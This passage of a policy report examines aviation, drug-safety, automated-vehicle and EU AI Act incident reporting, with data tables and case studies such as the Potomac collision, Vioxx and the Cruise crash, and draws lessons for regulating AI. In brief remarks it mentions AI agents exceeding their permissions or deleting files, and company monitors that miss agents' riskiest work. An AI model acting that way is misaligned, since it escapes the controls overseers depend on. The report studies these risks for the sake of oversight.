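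Even a clear pattern might not have reached the people flying the helicopters. The military flew 79% of the helicopter flights on the Washington routes close to the airport, but it did not take part in the exchange that let the FAA and airlines compare pilots' and controllers' reports. Nobody routinely told helicopter operators when one of their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm. Defence Department policy required the Army to analyse flight recordings from its Black Hawks for safety, but the Army did not do so, and an Army official testified that the department had refused to fund the work.

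Some local air traffic staff saw the danger, but the FAA failed to act on their recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. A former quality control specialist at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the tower look bad, and that she faced retaliation for raising concerns. The tower's operations manager disagreed and called its safety culture before the accident "robust".

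The FAA could have found the problem on Route 4 without searching for close encounters at all of the hundreds of airports it watches, which would probably produce many more false leads than real ones. A pattern is easy to find once a crash has shown where to look, but the FAA's own rules called for a review of helicopter routes every year, and anyone who reviewed Route 4 with the radar data would have seen helicopters above the limit close to landing aircraft. After the crash, the NTSB needed about five weeks to conclude that the distances were an "intolerable risk". The FAA had already restricted the airspace, and it took the dangerous section of the route off its charts three days after the NTSB's conclusion.

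### Having the data and using them

In January 2026 the NTSB made 50 recommendations, several of which concern the use of existing data. It asked the FAA to develop standard measures of how close aircraft come to each other, so that analysts can find dangerous places. It also wanted a way to promptly tell everyone involved about a close encounter, information that helicopter operators told investigators they would have valued. It asked the inspector general to audit the air traffic branch's safety management and data sharing and to publish the results. It asked the Army to start analysing flight recordings from helicopters that use busy airspace and to find out what stops its pilots from reporting problems.

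In July 2026, eighteen months after the crash, some of this had still not been done. Homendy wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the FAA and the other recipients must carry out all 50 recommendations to prevent another such accident.

The collision is poor evidence for ending the airlines' confidentiality. The most useful records belonged to the FAA, which could have studied them without breaking a promise. Giving inspectors access to the airlines' recordings might have helped in other ways, but it would have done little about a route that the FAA had drawn. Pooling did not prevent the crash either, although it made close encounters quick to count once somebody asked.

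The FAA lacked someone with the duty to ask about helicopters near that airport and the authority to move the route if they found a danger. At Denver, a team had a specific problem to solve and the FAA could change the approach path, although the work still took ten years. A regulator that wants to use its data for more than explaining accidents has to decide beforehand which figures it will check, how often, and what level will make it act.

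A low rate of flagged events could mislead an AI regulator in the same way if a company's monitors miss its agents' riskiest work. The regulator would need to know where the monitors are switched off as well as what they have flagged. It would also start with less information than the FAA, which both runs and regulates the airspace and so could check the airlines' data against its own radar.

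## The FDA's adverse event reports and the Sentinel system

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and monitors them once they are on sale. It relies on others to report what happened, because patients take most of their drugs at home and the FDA has no equivalent of the FAA's radar. Companies, doctors and patients send the FDA reports of harm, which it collects in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). It can also question insurers and health systems through a network called Sentinel. Their records show how many people took a drug and which of them later fell ill.

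### How a report reaches the FDA

Suppose a man's liver begins to fail two weeks after he starts a new drug. He or his doctor can report this to the FDA through its MedWatch programme, but neither has to. If either of them tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA.

The federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR, 2026) gives a company 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected, wherever in the world it happened. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue still counts as unexpected because it is more severe. The company reports other events every quarter for the first three years after approval, and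 once a year after that.

A company must report any adverse event associated with its drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", and filing a report is not an admission that the drug was to blame. If companies had to determine the cause first, they would have a good reason to delay. The exception is studies carried out after approval, where a 15-day report is due only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible.

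Each report gives the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose, the dates, the lot number and any other medicines. It also records whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient restarted it, which can be the best evidence of cause in a single case. The company replaces the patient's name with a code. It must investigate every 15-day case and send the FDA any new information within another 15 days. If a company fails to keep records or make its reports, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

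### What the database holds and who can see it

FAERS held 32,815,201 reports by 11 March 2026, of which about 2.9 million involved a death, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026). It has grown by more than two million reports a year since 2018, and nearly a third of all reports came from outside the United States. Consumers account for 48% of reports and health professionals for 48.8%, but the professional category includes reports submitted by manufacturers, so the split does not show how many doctors chose to report to the FDA themselves. The patient's age is missing from 38.5% of reports.

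The FDA has recently made adverse event reports easier to see. In August 2025 it switched from publishing new reports quarterly to publishing them daily, as HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025) describes. The change did not cover vaccines or medical devices. On 11 March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single public website that is to replace seven databases covering products from drugs to pet food. Together, those databases received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, according to the FDA (2026). AEMS covered drugs, vaccines and cosmetics first, and the agency planned to add devices by the end of May. It also intends to handle consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions through AEMS.

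The new website did not change companies' reporting duties. But in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis warned drug makers to expect more questions from consumers and plaintiffs' lawyers now that anyone can chart the reports for a product.

Until 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report certain well-known device problems in summaries that did not appear in its public database of device reports. A surgeon who searched the database without knowing this could have found far fewer failures than the FDA knew about and concluded that a device was safer than it was.

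### How analysts find a signal

A signal is a hint in the data that a drug may cause a particular harm. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to screen its adverse event reports for signals every two weeks and to publish a quarterly list of possible new risks. Congress dropped the two-week interval in 2016, according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified*. A drug's appearance on the list means only that the FDA is looking into the possible risk.

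Nobody can read two million reports a year with equal care, so analysts use statistics to choose where to look. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares how often a reaction appears in one drug's reports with how often it appears in everyone else's. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports naming the reaction | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 30 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
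| All other drugs | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The ratio is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. If the drug's reports resembled the rest, about 10 of them would name the reaction, and chance would produce 30 or more less than once in a million tries. The count matters as well as the ratio. A drug with 3 reports of the reaction out of 100 also has a ratio of 3, but chance would produce at least that many about 8% of the time.

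A ratio of 3 means that the reaction makes up three times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. It does not mean that patients on the drug are three times as likely to suffer the reaction, because the calculation leaves out how many people took the drug. With the same 30 reports, the ratio is 3 whether 100,000 people took the drug (300 reports per million patients) or 10 million did (3 per million).

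The ratio can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the reaction. Suppose a news story about nausea prompts 500 more people to report that they felt sick after taking the drug. The drug now has 1,500 reports, of which 30 still name the original reaction, and the ratio falls to 2. Reports of a very common side effect can hide a rarer one in the same way.

For these reasons, analysts treat a high ratio as grounds to investigate. They read the individual reports to see whether the timing fits and whether an illness or another medicine could explain what happened. If the risk looks real, the FDA can require a label change or a risk management plan, or gather more data.

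### What distorts the reports

*The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, an opinion article by drug safety researchers in The Scientist, cites expert estimates that people report only about 10% of adverse events. The share almost certainly varies from one reaction to another, since a doctor is more likely to report something strange than something she sees every week. Analysts therefore can't reliably estimate the number of events for a particular drug by multiplying its reports by ten.

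Publicity also changes the share. In the invented example, suppose a lawsuit makes the news and 30 more patients who had the reaction report it. The drug now has 60 such reports out of 1,030, and its ratio rises from 3 to 5.8, although the drug is no more dangerous than before.

Duplicates are another problem, because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event. The FDA warns that the data contain many duplicate and incomplete reports. If 10 of the 30 reports in the example were duplicates, the ratio would fall to about 2. AEMS does not calculate these ratios, so outside researchers have to remove the duplicates and calculate the ratios themselves.

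The lack of exposure data is harder to fix. Lakhan found that Humira had the most reports of any drug name, with 662,612, but a drug can collect many reports simply because many people have used it for a long time. Researchers can sometimes calculate a rate by using another source. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents*, a study of injected drugs that make heart scans clearer, compared FAERS counts with records from a hospital network in Georgia. The network logged side effects at 37 heart scanning laboratories and also recorded the injections, so the researchers could calculate events per 10,000 uses.

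People who see raw counts without this context can draw badly wrong conclusions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, anti-vaccine groups cited the number of deaths reported in the vaccine database as proof that vaccines had killed thousands of people. The reports were unverified, and someone can die after a vaccination for unrelated reasons. An article in The Scientist cites a 2022 survey in which only about one in four US adults understood this. The article criticizes the FDA for launching AEMS without formally asking outside experts for comment, and argues that a new user could miss the system's warnings. However, the old vaccine database carried similar warnings, and they did not prevent the misunderstanding. Better wording would probably not have made much difference to people who already distrusted the vaccines.

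### Why reports missed the danger of Vioxx

Adverse event reports work best when a harm is unusual enough for a doctor to suspect the drug, but the harms from rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, were common ones. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug than among those taking a placebo. Many people took Vioxx for arthritis, which is most common in older people, and older people often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug.

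This is hard to notice. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 older patients have a heart attack each year, and that a drug raises this to 15. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would see one extra heart attack every two years. Across 10 million patients, it would cause 50,000 extra heart attacks a year.

Reports of heart attacks, however many there are, cannot show how many would have happened without the drug. To work that out, the FDA needed to know how many people took the drug, how many of them had heart attacks, and how often similar people who did not take it had them. A clinical trial large enough to provide these figures takes years, but insurers already had much of the information in their files.

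### How Sentinel works

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress ordered the FDA to build an active surveillance system, which would let the agency search for harm instead of waiting for reports. The FDA Amendments Act required access to data on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012, according to the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016). The pilot, Mini-Sentinel, had reached about 99 million health plan members by July 2011. *Design considerations, architecture, and use of the Mini-Sentinel distributed data system* gives the total as 316 million person-years of observation.

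*Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* describes how the FDA persuaded insurers and health systems to take part in Sentinel. The agency let them help design the system and keep almost complete control of their own records. It also hired a private organisation to run Sentinel and limited its use to safety research. These terms resemble those that brought airlines into ASIAS, except that the MITRE Corporation holds the airlines' data in one place.

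The FDA requires each partner to translate its billing and medical records into the Sentinel Common Data Model, so that a prescription or a diagnosis looks the same in every partner's database. An analyst can then write one program that runs on all of them. Sentinel also has reusable standard programs, which the FDA's *CDER Conversation* credits with increasing the speed and number of the agency's safety studies.

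A question travels through the network as a distributed query. Slides from HDRN Canada (2024), a health data research network, set out the steps:

1. A user, such as an FDA scientist, submits a question to the Sentinel Operations Center, and analysts turn it into a program.
2. Each partner retrieves the program.
3. The partner's staff review it and run it on their own records.
4. The program produces a set of results at each site.
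5. The staff review the results and send them back over a secure network.
6. The operations centre combines the results from all the partners and gives them to the user.

Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a blood pressure drug causes a certain illness. It asks three partners to compare patients on that drug with patients on another one. This is what they might send back, again with invented numbers:

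| Partner | Cases and person-years, drug in question | Cases and person-years, comparison drug |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 30 in 100,000 | 40 in 200,000 |
| Insurer B | 12 in 50,000 | 10 in 50,000 |
| Health system C | 18 in 50,000 | 30 in 150,000 |
| Total | 60 in 200,000 | 80 in 400,000 |

The rates are 30 and 20 cases per 100,000 person-years, so the drug is associated with one extra case per 10,000 patients a year. The FDA gets this answer from twelve numbers, without seeing any patient's file. A real study would also adjust for differences between the groups, such as age, and might require somewhat more detailed output. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, partners typically return results in summary form.

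Sentinel also has weaknesses. Insurers record what they pay for, so over-the-counter painkillers are usually missing. If a patient changes insurer, two partners may each hold part of the patient's records, and keeping the partners' records separate makes those parts harder to link. Doctors also choose who gets which drug, so patients on one drug may have been sicker to begin with than patients on another. Statistical adjustment can reduce that problem, but only for recorded differences.

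### A blood pressure drug and skin cancer

The FDA used Sentinel to study hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug it first approved in 1959. The drug makes skin more sensitive to sunlight, and studies had linked it to skin cancer. The Medical Letter describes a Danish study in which the odds of having taken hydrochlorothiazide were 1.75 times as high among people with squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, as among people without it. For basal cell carcinoma, another common type, the odds were 1.08 times as high. The link grew stronger with the total dose.

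The FDA then compared patients taking hydrochlorothiazide with patients taking ACE inhibitors, another type of blood pressure drug, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *FDA Labeling Change*. Because both treat the same condition, the comparison is fairer than one with people who take no medicine.

The FDA found about one extra case of squamous cell carcinoma a year for every 16,000 patients taking hydrochlorothiazide. For white patients who had taken at least 50,000 milligrams in total, it was about one extra case a year for every 6,700 patients, according to MDedge's *FDA updates hydrochlorothiazide label to include nonmelanoma skin cancer risk*. Someone who takes 25 milligrams a day would reach that total after about five and a half years.

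On 20 August 2020 the FDA approved a new label that describes the risk and advises patients to protect their skin from the sun and have regular skin cancer checks. The drug stayed on sale. The agency considered the added risk small and noted that treatment for these cancers usually succeeds.

A doctor with 200 patients on hydrochlorothiazide would see one extra case of skin cancer about every 80 years, and would probably attribute it to sun exposure. Individual reports could hardly have measured so small a risk. Researchers using other data found the problem first, and Sentinel then gave the FDA an estimate from US patients. From that estimate, the agency concluded that a warning was more sensible than withdrawing the drug. Researchers later used the same network to study whether the warning had affected prescribing, in *Use of Hydrochlorothiazide in the United States Following Label Update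 About Skin* (2024).

### What an AI regulator could borrow from FAERS

The rule that a company must report harm before anyone has established its cause would suit AI well. A developer that learned someone had died after long conversations with its chatbot could report the death without conceding that the chatbot caused it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) studies reporting systems for drugs, transport and cybersecurity and recommends a similar mix for AI, in which developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events and users and other companies could report anything else voluntarily. It also recommends reporting AI failures in medical devices through the FDA's existing channels, which seems sensible because the agency's staff already know the devices.

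Gailmard and colleagues also argue that a report triggered by an actual event leaves a company less room for judgement than a periodic statement about its own risks. This is true of drugs partly because an event counts as expected only if it is on the drug's label. Most AI products have no equivalent document that a regulator has reviewed. A regulator could require each developer to file a list of known failures and to quickly report any serious failure not on it. The regulator would have to review the lists, or developers could avoid urgent reports by listing every failure they could imagine. It should also collect periodic reports of the listed failures, as the FDA does for expected events, since a known problem can become more frequent.

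Most of the details in a drug report have a rough counterpart in AI. The lot number corresponds to the model version, the dose to the amount of use, and the other medicines to the software tools connected to the model. The cause is easier to test with AI. A doctor would usually be reckless to restart a drug that might have damaged a patient's liver, but a developer can rerun the same input as often as it likes if it has kept the model version and the logs. It should run the test many times because a model may answer differently each time.

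The proportional reporting ratio would be harder to apply to AI. It works for drugs because the comparison group contains thousands of other products. If one chatbot accounts for most of the reports about AI, there may be too few reports about other systems to establish a baseline. Analysts could instead compare versions of the same chatbot, if people kept reporting at the same rate after each update. The ratio also requires a standard vocabulary. The FDA codes reactions with an international medical dictionary, and without something similar for AI, one company could record an incident as an "unauthorised action" while another recorded the same kind of incident as a "tool error".

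The FDA can threaten to withdraw a drug's approval if its maker does not report adverse events. Developers can sell most AI models without such approval, so a regulator would have to rely on fines or a power to halt the service.

### Why Sentinel would be harder to copy

Insurers know how many people take a drug because they pay for the prescriptions, and most of them have no interest in making the drug look safe. AI developers hold most of the usage records for their own products. A regulator that asked a developer for its incident and session counts would therefore depend on the company it was checking for both figures in the incident rate. If the company overstated its sessions by half, perhaps by counting automated requests as conversations, its incident rate would look a third lower than it was. The regulator could compare the figures with those of cloud hosts and large customers, but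 each of these has records of only part of the product's use.

A distributed query could run on a developer's servers, and researchers already have ways to summarise chat logs without showing an analyst the individual conversations. But Sentinel trusts its partners to run the program properly and lets them review the results before sending them. That is reasonable when an insurer is answering a question about somebody else's drug, but a developer would be answering one about its own product, so the regulator would need a way to confirm that the program had run unaltered on all the relevant records. The promise to use the data only for safety would also reassure a developer less, because a finding that its product was unsafe is probably what it fears most.

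The greatest obstacle is that few organisations can see both the use of an AI system and its consequences. An insurer may have records of both a patient's prescription and her hospital stay three months later. A chatbot company has the conversation but usually does not know what the user did next, and the hospital that treats him may not know he used a chatbot. Linking the two would require matching users to their medical records, which would intrude on their privacy far more than a Sentinel query does.

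For this reason, a system modelled on Sentinel would be better at measuring what AI systems do, such as how often agents exceed their permissions, than what later happens to the people who use them. The main exceptions are organisations that already track what happens to the people they use AI on. A hospital with an AI tool that helps with diagnosis can record when its doctors consulted the tool, what it recommended and how each patient fared. If many hospitals kept these records in a common format, a regulator could compare patients whose doctors used the tool with similar patients whose doctors did not, much as the FDA compared two types of blood pressure drug.

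## Crash and mileage data from automated vehicles

Automated cars are AI systems in everyday use, and US regulators already collect data on them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes but not how many miles their cars drive. California collects crash reports too, and mileage for some kinds of system.

### What companies must report to NHTSA

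Carmakers do not need NHTSA's approval before they sell a new model. The agency mostly acts afterwards, by finding defects and pressing for recalls, so it needs to learn of failures quickly. Before 2021 its sources of timely crash reports were limited and inconsistent across companies, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies (FreightWaves, *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

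The order covers two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The deadline depends on the system and the damage:

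| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly |

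The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. This resembles the FDA's rule that drug makers must report harm before anyone knows the cause. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

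Each report gives the vehicle, the place, the time, the speed before the crash and a written narrative of what happened. NHTSA publishes the reports every month. A company may ask the agency to keep three items secret: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025 to reduce the work of reporting. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let companies develop faster, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The agency dropped its one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. It added the $1,000 threshold for automated cars. Companies with nothing to report no longer have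 to file each month, and usually only one company has to report each crash.

NHTSA estimates that the industry now spends 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,319. That is the equivalent of about ten full-time workers across roughly 110 companies.

The damage threshold excludes many cases in which another driver bumped a stationary automated car, but it also excludes some that matter. For example, NHTSA no longer receives a report if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, causing $900 of damage. Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer organisation, was concerned about the reports NHTSA would no longer receive and said the amendment did not meaningfully address under-reporting. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for filing crash reports months late, which Tesla blamed on a fault in its data collection.

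In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the 2025 version of its reporting order unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it rejected suggestions that companies also report near misses and total mileage, or that an independent party verify the reports. It said that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

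Crash reports do seem to give early warning. NHTSA (2026) opened a deeper investigation into about 3.2 million Teslas because their driver-assistance software may fail to detect when poor visibility has impaired it, and so may not warn the driver. The agency learned of seven of the nine crashes behind the investigation from the order's reports or from the media. Crash reports alone can show that several crashes share a cause, but a regulator also needs mileage to find out whether the cars are getting safer.

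### What California adds

Two California agencies oversee automated cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and for commercial use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry paying passengers.

The DMV has long required companies that test automated cars to report any collision within 10 days, even one with only minor damage. Each year they also report their test cars' mileage and number of disengagements, the DMV's term for when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Disengagements are a poor measure of safety because a company can reduce the number by telling its drivers to intervene less. In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck, along with regular mileage figures. Hard braking is a useful measure of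 near misses, which NHTSA does not collect data on.

The CPUC receives quarterly data on robotaxi trips, including where they began and ended and how far the cars drove with and without passengers. Under rules revised in November 2024, companies must now also report stoppages, in which a car halts in the road and cannot continue by itself. NHTSA would rarely receive reports of these because its order covers only crashes. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets, but the federal order did not require the company to report a stopped car that neither hit anything nor caused a collision.

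Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This gives the state a record of violations that does not depend on the company noticing them.

California's mileage rules do not cover driver assistance. When a Tesla owner supervises the car's Full Self-Driving software, the law treats the owner as the driver, and the miles do not count as automated.

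### From crash counts to crash rates

NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving, though far more cars on US roads have driver assistance. The totals alone don't show that automated cars are more dangerous, because the order requires their operators to report minor crashes that other carmakers don't have to report.

Comparisons between carmakers have the same weakness, because the order's reports contain no mileage. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla files roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes in total. He also believes that Tesla's customers drive more miles with these systems than any other company's, so the share alone does not show that Tesla's systems are worse. Tesla claims that its software greatly reduces crashes. Senator Markey's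 office questioned the data behind that claim in a letter to NHTSA, and the order's reports cannot show whether the claim is true.

Waymo publishes its mileage, which makes a rate possible. In December 2023 its researchers reported that its cars had driven 7.14 million miles with no one at the wheel, and had been in 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That is about three crashes. The researchers estimated that human drivers in the same places would have had 2.78 per million miles:

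2.78 crashes per million miles × 7.14 million miles ≈ 20 crashes

Waymo's rate is based on three crashes, so one more would have raised it by a third. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per million miles, which is still less than half the human figure. The human figure is the weaker part of the comparison because people often do not report minor crashes, and the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. They also worked for Waymo, which benefited from a high estimate.

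Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against the federal reports, but they mostly have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. NHTSA can demand mileage during an investigation, though this would give it figures only for companies it already suspected. In June 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency is preparing another rule that would identify measures for tracking the safety of automated vehicles, according to an Office of Management and Budget notice.

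### What Waymo and Tesla kept secret

In January 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret. Someone had requested the application under the state's public records law, and the department left Waymo to defend its redactions in court. The redacted passages covered how the cars handle certain conditions, when they call for human help and how Waymo analyses collisions. Waymo argued that the passages were trade secrets and that releasing them would discourage companies from investing in the technology. Supporters of disclosure argued that people who share the streets with driverless cars should know how the company deals with emergencies. In February a Sacramento judge issued an injunction that kept the passages secret.

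Tesla has fought to keep details of its crash reports from the public. These reports are closer to the incident data an AI regulator would want. According to Lambert, Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while General Motors (GM), Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing details. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports that Tesla told the court rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its software worked. In a filing quoted by The Drive, Tesla said this could cause "financial and economic harm".

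In 2026 the judge mostly agreed with Tesla. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the software versions and narratives could stay secret because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But NHTSA had not shown that disclosing whether each car was within its designed conditions would cause any harm.

Tesla's argument is strongest for the software version, because a rival could use it to work out how much each update improved the system. It is much weaker for a plain account of a crash. Other carmakers publish such accounts, and Tesla's robotaxi narratives became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which a remote employee was driving. In one, the employee drove up a kerb and into a metal fence. Without the narratives, a reader would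 probably have blamed the software for both crashes.

The driver-assistance narratives were still secret in September 2026. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on when the fatal crashes happened. Tesla had redacted the reasons. Lambert has been identifying some fatal crashes by matching the published city, vehicle and time with local news stories. This works only for crashes that made the news, but it shows that redacting a few items does not make a report anonymous.

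NHTSA itself receives the full text. It can also ask for more information, as it did in March 2026 about eight reported crashes. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked NHTSA to keep the marked answers secret too. The public cannot use these answers to judge whether NHTSA is doing its job.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which GM owned. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

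Cruise staff briefed regulators the next day. They already knew about the dragging, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, but did not mention it. They played a video of the crash and expected the regulators to notice the dragging, although a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. The DMV said its staff saw only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order.

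The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October, eleven days after the crash. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly for misrepresenting safety information.

Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. These payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that was costing GM billions of dollars. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped its driverless service across the country within days of the suspension, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

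### Checking the reports and limiting the secrecy

Cruise's omission came to light because a full recording existed and two agencies compared what they knew. An AI regulator could secure both conditions from the start by requiring companies to send the relevant logs soon after their first account of an incident and giving agencies the right to share them. NHTSA objects that verification would delay the first report, which is a good reason to accept that report unchecked, but regulators could still check a sample of reports afterwards.

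NHTSA also looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, which exist because crashes happen in public. If an AI agent deletes files on a developer's own servers, there may be no police report and no witness outside the company, so an AI regulator would need inspections more than NHTSA does. The regulator would also need a penalty that deters companies, and the Cruise case suggests that the power to suspend a service matters more than fines of this size.

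Both regulators got the information despite trade-secret claims, but the claims kept outsiders from checking it. Cruise should have described the dragging in the narrative. A witness or firefighter who reads a published narrative can notice such an omission, but when a company redacts the whole text, only the regulator can.

NHTSA tells companies to redact only the specific words that need protection, but Tesla's reports show that this instruction is not enough. An AI regulator could require companies to describe what the system did and who was harmed in a section that is always public, and let them request confidentiality only for a separate technical section.

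An AI regulator could decline to promise secrecy for descriptions of incidents, as NHTSA does for most items on its crash form. It should announce this before the first report arrives, because under US records law a promise of secrecy can help a company keep its information private. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises a case about Tesla records in which the judge upheld the secrecy and noted that NHTSA had given Tesla such a promise.

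## Incident reports and information requests under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was the first broad law on AI, and it contains two duties to report incidents. One covers companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and will have little effect until December 2027. The other covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which run chatbots, agents and many other products. This second duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

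The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is therefore the tool's provider. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities oversee most other AI systems.

### The definition of a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

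- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because people often act on what an AI system recommends. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, explains that an incident can count even if the harm came from a human decision based on the system's output. If a doctor follows an AI tool's wrong advice and seriously injures a patient, that could be a serious incident. If the doctor notices the mistake in time, it is a near miss, and the Act does not require a report.

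Breaches of fundamental rights will probably be the hardest category to apply, since a provider may need a lawyer to tell whether its software has discriminated illegally. A legal commentary, *AI Act incident notification*, questions whether all member states can interpret the definition the same way. If they do not, one country may have more reports than another simply because its authority is stricter.

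### Reports on high-risk systems

A system is usually high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement, or if it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

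| Event | Latest day for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 |
| Death | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects people in several member states. An example would be a recruitment tool that illegally rejected older applicants in four member states.

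These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely, and after a death it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The FDA's rule for drug makers leaves less room for delay because it does not depend on whether the drug caused the harm. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if the system led to the harm, so a provider that doubts the link may decide it has nothing to report.

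The provider normally reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened, or to the AI Office if that office oversees the system. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

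Providers that already have to report incidents under other EU laws generally report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of a bank, which would report discriminatory loan decisions under the AI Act but major computer failures under financial rules. Medical devices have a similar exception. These exceptions save companies from reporting the same event twice, but an AI authority that relied on Article 73 reports would miss most injuries caused by AI in medical devices.

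### When the high-risk duty starts

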